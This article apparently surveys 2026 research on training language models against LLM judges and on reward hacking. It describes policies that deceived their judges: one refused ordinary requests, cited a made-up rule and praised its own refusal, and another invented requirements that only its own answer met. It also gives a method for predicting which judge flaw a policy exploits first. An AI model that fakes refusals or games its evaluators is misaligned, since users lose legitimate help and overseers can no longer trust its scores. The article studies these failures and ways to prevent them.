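Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 9. It correctly gives ordinary answers a 5, but it gives a 9 to one odd kind of worthless answer, which the policy produces once in a thousand attempts. A test set of 700 answers would contain none of these about half the time, so the judge could easily get a perfect test result.

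In training, the policy writes many thousands of answers, and the odd kind soon turns up. If it appears once in a GRPO group of eight, it gets a large positive advantage, so it becomes more likely, turns up more often and gets rewarded again. A penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this down. With penalty weight β, the policy that does best overall gives each answer y a probability proportional to

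p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀ is its probability before training and r is its reward. The odd answers score 4 points more than the others, so with β = 1 their odds rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and they make up 5% of the output. With β = 0.5 the factor is e⁸, or about 3,000, and they make up 75%. The judge, and its accuracy on the test set, is the same in both cases.

It also matters whether a judge's errors point the same way. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show this for DPO. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A correct verdict gives a loss of −log σ(βΔ), a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ), and the gradients of the two losses differ by

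β∇Δ

so the effect of a wrong verdict depends on the pair. Take two judges that are each wrong on 10 pairs out of 100. If the first wrongly favours the longer answer five times and the shorter one five times, its errors roughly cancel as far as length is concerned. If the second favours the longer answer all ten times, its errors add up, and the policy learns to write at greater length. Both judges have an accuracy of 90%.

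### Judges that learned from gpt-oss-120b

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of judges and then trained policies on the judges' rewards. Their gold-standard judge, whose scores count as the truth in the experiment, was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained the other judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of its judgments.

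The non-reasoning judges learned by fine-tuning to output the score alone. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its score, and then went through GRPO with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

or −1 for an unusable output. A judge that says 5 when the gold score is 7 gets 0.95, and one that says 1 gets 0.56. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. It cut the share of malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to below 1%, so the reasoning judges owed most of what they knew to distillation.

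The researchers measured agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, where disagreement is the squared difference between scores. Multiplied by 100, alpha was 41.73 for Qwen3-14B as a prompted judge without reasoning and 87.82 after fine-tuning, so training cut the squared disagreement from 58% of the chance level to 12%. The trained reasoning judges did about as well on this test, scoring 85.94 at 4B and 89.34 at 8B.

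The policies were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 requests that the judges hadn't seen. The reward was each judge's expected score. A full run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, half of which ran only the judge.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. The researchers also tried penalizing the Llama policy for drifting from its starting model while training it with the 14B judge, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented the fall.

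The policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also reached nearly perfect rewards, but this time gpt-oss-120b gave them high scores too. Its scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

### What the high scores were for

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had stopped answering requests. Asked for a short essay about good habits, it refused, cited a made-up rule against the request, and added text praising its own refusal. It used the same approach in every output they read. In the published example, gpt-oss-120b accepts the made-up rule in its reasoning and gives the output a 9.

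The judges' prompt already warned about answers designed to win high scores, because a preliminary experiment had produced some. The researchers rewrote the prompt several more times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's, the policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). It did less well on the benchmark's hard prompts, scoring 39.1%. The two Qwen policies scored lower than this one.

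A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge went further, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary small model, scored 18.6% and 14.2%. The Llama policy's outputs added invented requirements to the user's request that only its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real.

In the reported cases, the policy earned high scores from the gold-standard judge by deceiving it. The results show that a leaderboard position from a single prompted judge can be meaningless as a measure of quality, since few readers would consider an 8B Llama model from 2024 as good as o3. They don't show that reasoning judges produce better answers.

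### Runs without distillation, with rubrics and with less reasoning

Further runs varied one part of the recipe at a time. The table sets each judge's agreement beside the result for its policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies as scored by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Similar reward hacking |
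| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.88 | More severe hacking than with 200 tokens |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 85.99 | Stronger, but below the full version on average |
| 4B, distilled, full reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.34 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement was a non-reasoning judge that received a rubric for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b. Policies trained against it still hacked the reward. At 4B, removing distillation lowered agreement by less than one point but completely changed the outcome of training. Agreement on a fixed test was therefore a very poor predictor of what would happen in training.

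The comparison of reasoning lengths is slightly confounded, because the judges with the shortest reasoning were trained on about 125,000 examples and the others on about 165,000. Judge size also had some effect. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge showed milder reward hacking than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but they too eventually got worse. Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason but not fine-tuned as a judge, produced very little improvement.

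Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning to train strong policies. But their results could also arise because a judge that copies gpt-oss-120b's reasoning copies its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to fool the copy can also fool the original. The other judges would have different weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those would score poorly when gpt-oss-120b evaluates it. If so, the student judge inherits its teacher's weaknesses, much as student judges inherit a preference for their teacher's own answers.

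The experiment can't settle the question. The same trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used as a teacher in this experiment, so the weakness isn't unique to gpt-oss-120b. The slow rise before step 700 may also include some real improvement. Human ratings of the policies at several points in training would show how much, but the study didn't include any.

### When answer-only judges did better

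Raychev and colleagues ran a similar comparison on creative writing and got an apparently opposite result. They used pairs of stories from Reddit and counted the story with more votes as the better one. The gold-standard judge was a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on these votes to give a verdict without reasoning. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

Smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6B to 14B, were then trained on this model's verdicts, the answer-only judges by fine-tuning and the reasoning judges by GRPO. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the held-out pairs at every size. At 4B, for instance, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%.

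For policy training, the researchers used online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing fresh pairs of answers and the judge picks the better one. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which its verdicts cancelled out. They rated the policies in Elo points, the scale used for chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With a 4B judge and a 4B policy, the highest ratings from the gold-standard judge were as follows:

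| 4B judge | Highest rating | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, answer-only | 961 | – |
| Trained, reasoning | 803 | 501 |
| Untrained, reasoning | 542 | 542 |
| Untrained, answer-only | 476 | – |

A lead of 158 points means the gold-standard judge should prefer the first policy's story about 71% of the time. The policy with the trained reasoning judge also clearly shows reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. At step 460 it was behind the policy with the untrained judge, although the ratings fluctuate a lot and it had been ahead ten steps earlier.

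The answer-only judge led to the higher peak rating in seven of eight combinations of judge and policy size. The exception used the smallest policy, at 0.6B. The lead averaged 126 points, but it was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings in only five of the eight combinations. Each combination had a single training run.

Using a judge larger than the policy improved results. With a 4B policy, replacing a 4B answer-only judge with a 14B one raised the average of the five best ratings from 1,467 to 1,630 (on a separate scale from the table above). A more accurate judge didn't always produce a stronger policy, however. A 4B reasoning judge saved after 250 steps of its own training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a stronger policy than the version saved after 300 steps, with 82.3% accuracy.

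### Why the two studies disagree

The designs differ in almost every respect.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Short stories |
| Gold-standard judge | Reasons before scoring | Gives only a verdict |
| Reasoning judges learned from | The gold-standard judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts |
| Judge's output | Mainly scores from 0 to 9 | Choice between two answers |
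| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Higher gold ratings with | Distilled reasoning judges | Answer-only judges, usually |

How the reasoning judges were trained probably matters most. Raychev's judges never saw the gold-standard judge's reasoning, because that judge doesn't write any. The most similar judges in the other study are those trained without distillation, and policies hacked those too, so the two studies agree on this point.

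In both studies, policies got the highest gold ratings when their judge most resembled the gold-standard judge. One study had a gold-standard judge that reasons, and judges that copied its reasoning did best. The other had an answer-only gold-standard judge, made by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model, and answer-only judges made by fine-tuning other Qwen3 models did best. Raychev and colleagues offer a version of this explanation as a hypothesis, but they didn't test it. Training each kind of judge under each kind of gold standard would be a fair test.

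If the explanation is right, neither study shows much about which judge produces better writing. A small check in the story study supports that doubt. A much larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the policies' stories at their peak ratings and picked the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear preference. With 4B judges, where the gold ratings had been 961 and 803, it picked that policy's story in only 17 of 40, and 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line.

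The length of training may also matter. In the gpt-oss-120b study, the deceptive outputs appeared late in a run that had larger batches and more than twice as many steps as the story study. The story study may have stopped before anything similar could develop.

Penalizing drift from the starting model is not a simple fix, because a strong penalty limits the changes that the gold-standard judge rates higher as well as those it rates lower. In the story study, weaker penalties gave higher gold ratings, and the best rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002.

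### Predicting which error a policy will exploit first

Testers can find flaws in a judge before training starts, but a judge may have many flaws and a policy may never find most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way to tell which one it will find first. For each known kind of worthless answer, they multiply two rates:

exposure = (how often the policy produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

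The policy wrote 256 answers per training step. Suppose 1% of them are bad in a way that the judge accepts 90% of the time. The policy then collects about 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 undeserved rewards per step. If another kind of bad answer makes up 4% of the total and the judge accepts it 40% of the time, the policy collects about 4.1. The policy will probably exploit the second kind first because it brings in more reward, even though it looks less serious in a test of the judge.

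The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with known answers, where the judge compares the policy's answer with the correct one. They used 14 kinds of answer that contain no real work, such as a bare claim to be correct. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers on its own (19 times in 174,760 attempts), so they fine-tuned it on small amounts of each kind and varied the amounts between runs.

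The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12 runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The policy exploited flaws with twice the exposure about twice as early, and in these runs it exploited no flaw with an exposure below about 1.9 rewards per step.

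Fine-tuning one of the judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to check answers raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9% but made it easier to fool. The original accepted two of the worthless answers on 13% and 37% of problems, while the fine-tuned version accepted them on 63% and 61%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problems, one set hard and the other easy, it exploited a flaw in just the hard run in 7 pairs and in just the easy run in none. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, so the reward for an accepted fake is far above its group's average, giving it about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on an easy problem. But the hard and easy problems also came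 from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the result.

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six, they had taught the policy only two kinds of bad answer, chosen so that one of the two rates would predict the wrong kind. Exposure predicted the right kind in all six. In the other four, they blocked one flaw with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it, and exposure predicted correctly in three. Blocking the flaw that a policy had exploited in an earlier run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another flaw. Bias substitution, where correcting one bias shifts a policy to another, follows the same pattern.

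The method takes little compute, since 4,000 sampled answers were enough to estimate what the policy produces. But it predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a flaw that the judge accepted even more often took over later. It also covers only flaws that someone has already listed. The elaborate refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b emerged after hundreds of steps and were probably too rare at the start to appear in any sample. The evidence so far comes from one small policy, 300 steps of training and flaws that the researchers planted.

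### Rewards from rankings

Some of the trouble comes from how developers turn a judge's verdicts into numbers. Wang and colleagues found that a generative reward model's lead over a scalar one mostly disappeared when the generative model's token probabilities were used as rewards. In a model that reasons before scoring a single answer, they found that 42% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9. GRPO then treats answers with rewards near 1 as about equally good.

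Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) computes rewards using only the judge's choices between answers. In the first version, the judge compares each of the eight answers with the other seven, and an answer's reward is proportional to its number of wins. If the wins run from 7 down to 0, the best answer gets an advantage of +1.53, the next +1.09, and so on down to −1.53, so each rank gets a different advantage.

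In the second version, the judge compares each answer with eight anchors, which are answers that a reference policy wrote in advance. The anchors don't change as the policy improves, so rewards are comparable throughout training. Either version can run the judge eight times on each pair and take the majority verdict.

The table gives results for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before answering, with judges of the same size. The number of comparisons is for one request with eight answers.

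| Source of the reward | Comparisons | Training time | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | – | 8.2 hours | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| Token probability | 8 | 10.5 hours | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Wins against the other answers | 28 | 13.2 hours | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| The same, with 8 votes | 224 | 15.2 hours | 40.0% | 47.4% |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 10.6 hours | 39.4% | 47.8% |
| The same, with 8 votes | 512 | 11.8 hours | 41.3% | 48.6% |

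Wang and colleagues present anchors as needing less computation, partly because they describe the number of comparisons in the first version as growing with m log m for m answers. It actually grows with m(m − 1)/2, which strengthens the case for anchors in large groups. But at the settings in the table, anchors need 64 comparisons and the first version needs only 28. Anchors save comparisons only if there are fewer than (m − 1)/2 of them, or at most three for a group of eight. The shorter training times must therefore have another cause, perhaps the way the comparisons run in parallel, and might not carry over to different hardware.

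Extra computation doesn't explain RRC's gains. With 3B judges, the token-probability method scored at most 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when given the same number of judgments as RRC, while the two versions of RRC scored 36.4% and 35.8%.

AlpacaEval 2 relies on a prompted judge, and a policy can score well with prompted judges without getting better. The MATH-500 results are stronger evidence because those problems have checkable answers, and there the best version gained 7.4 points over token probabilities. But ranking doesn't prevent reward hacking. The pairwise judge in the gpt-oss-120b study rewarded each answer by its share of wins against the rest of its group, which is the same method as the first version of RRC. The policy trained with it learned to deceive GPT-4.1. Training also took about six times as long as with scores.

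### Training the judge along with the policy

A judge that stays fixed during training keeps rewarding the same mistake. Developers can instead keep training the judge on the policy's latest answers, so that it learns to recognize tricks as they spread. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar approach but didn't try it.

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, did. Their judge gets no labels for quality. It sees good answers from a reference collection mixed with the policy's answers, and learns to tell which is which. The policy's reward is the probability that the judge gives to its answer's having come from the collection. For an ideal judge, this is

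p_ref(y) / (p_ref(y) + p_policy(y))

where the two terms are how often the collection and the policy give answer y. Suppose 20% of the reference answers have a certain feature. While only 5% of the policy's answers have it, an answer with the feature earns 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. Once the policy matches the collection, the reward drops to 0.5, and if the policy overdoes the feature and uses it 60% of the time, the reward is 0.25. A trick that never appears in the collection earns nothing at all once the judge has learned to spot it.

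Real judges are imperfect, and training a judge and a policy against each other is hard to keep stable. If the judge becomes too good too early, every answer from the policy gets a reward near zero, and the policy has nothing to learn from. Bou and colleagues therefore skip the judge's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold. In their last experiment, they also included some of the policy's older answers in the judge's training data to keep it from forgetting earlier tricks. They took the rewards from a slowly updated copy of the judge to prevent sudden changes between steps.

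The first tests of the method used tasks where a program could check the results, but the program was kept out of training. On four-digit multiplication, policies trained with 1.7B and 4B judges matched one trained on exact rewards. On a task that combines code and arithmetic, a 32B judge led to better results than exact rewards, but only after 4,000 steps, and the policies with exact rewards had trained for less time. Larger judges did better, even though none of them wrote any reasoning.

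They then trained a policy to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the title alone. Both scientists and language models were worse at telling its abstracts from real ones than at spotting abstracts written by leading commercial models.

The method needs a collection of good answers, which many developers don't have. It also rewards resemblance, so an answer better than anything in the collection would score badly for being different. This isn't a problem for multiplication, where an answer has to be correct to resemble the correct one. But a grant abstract can look real and still describe a study that isn't worth funding.
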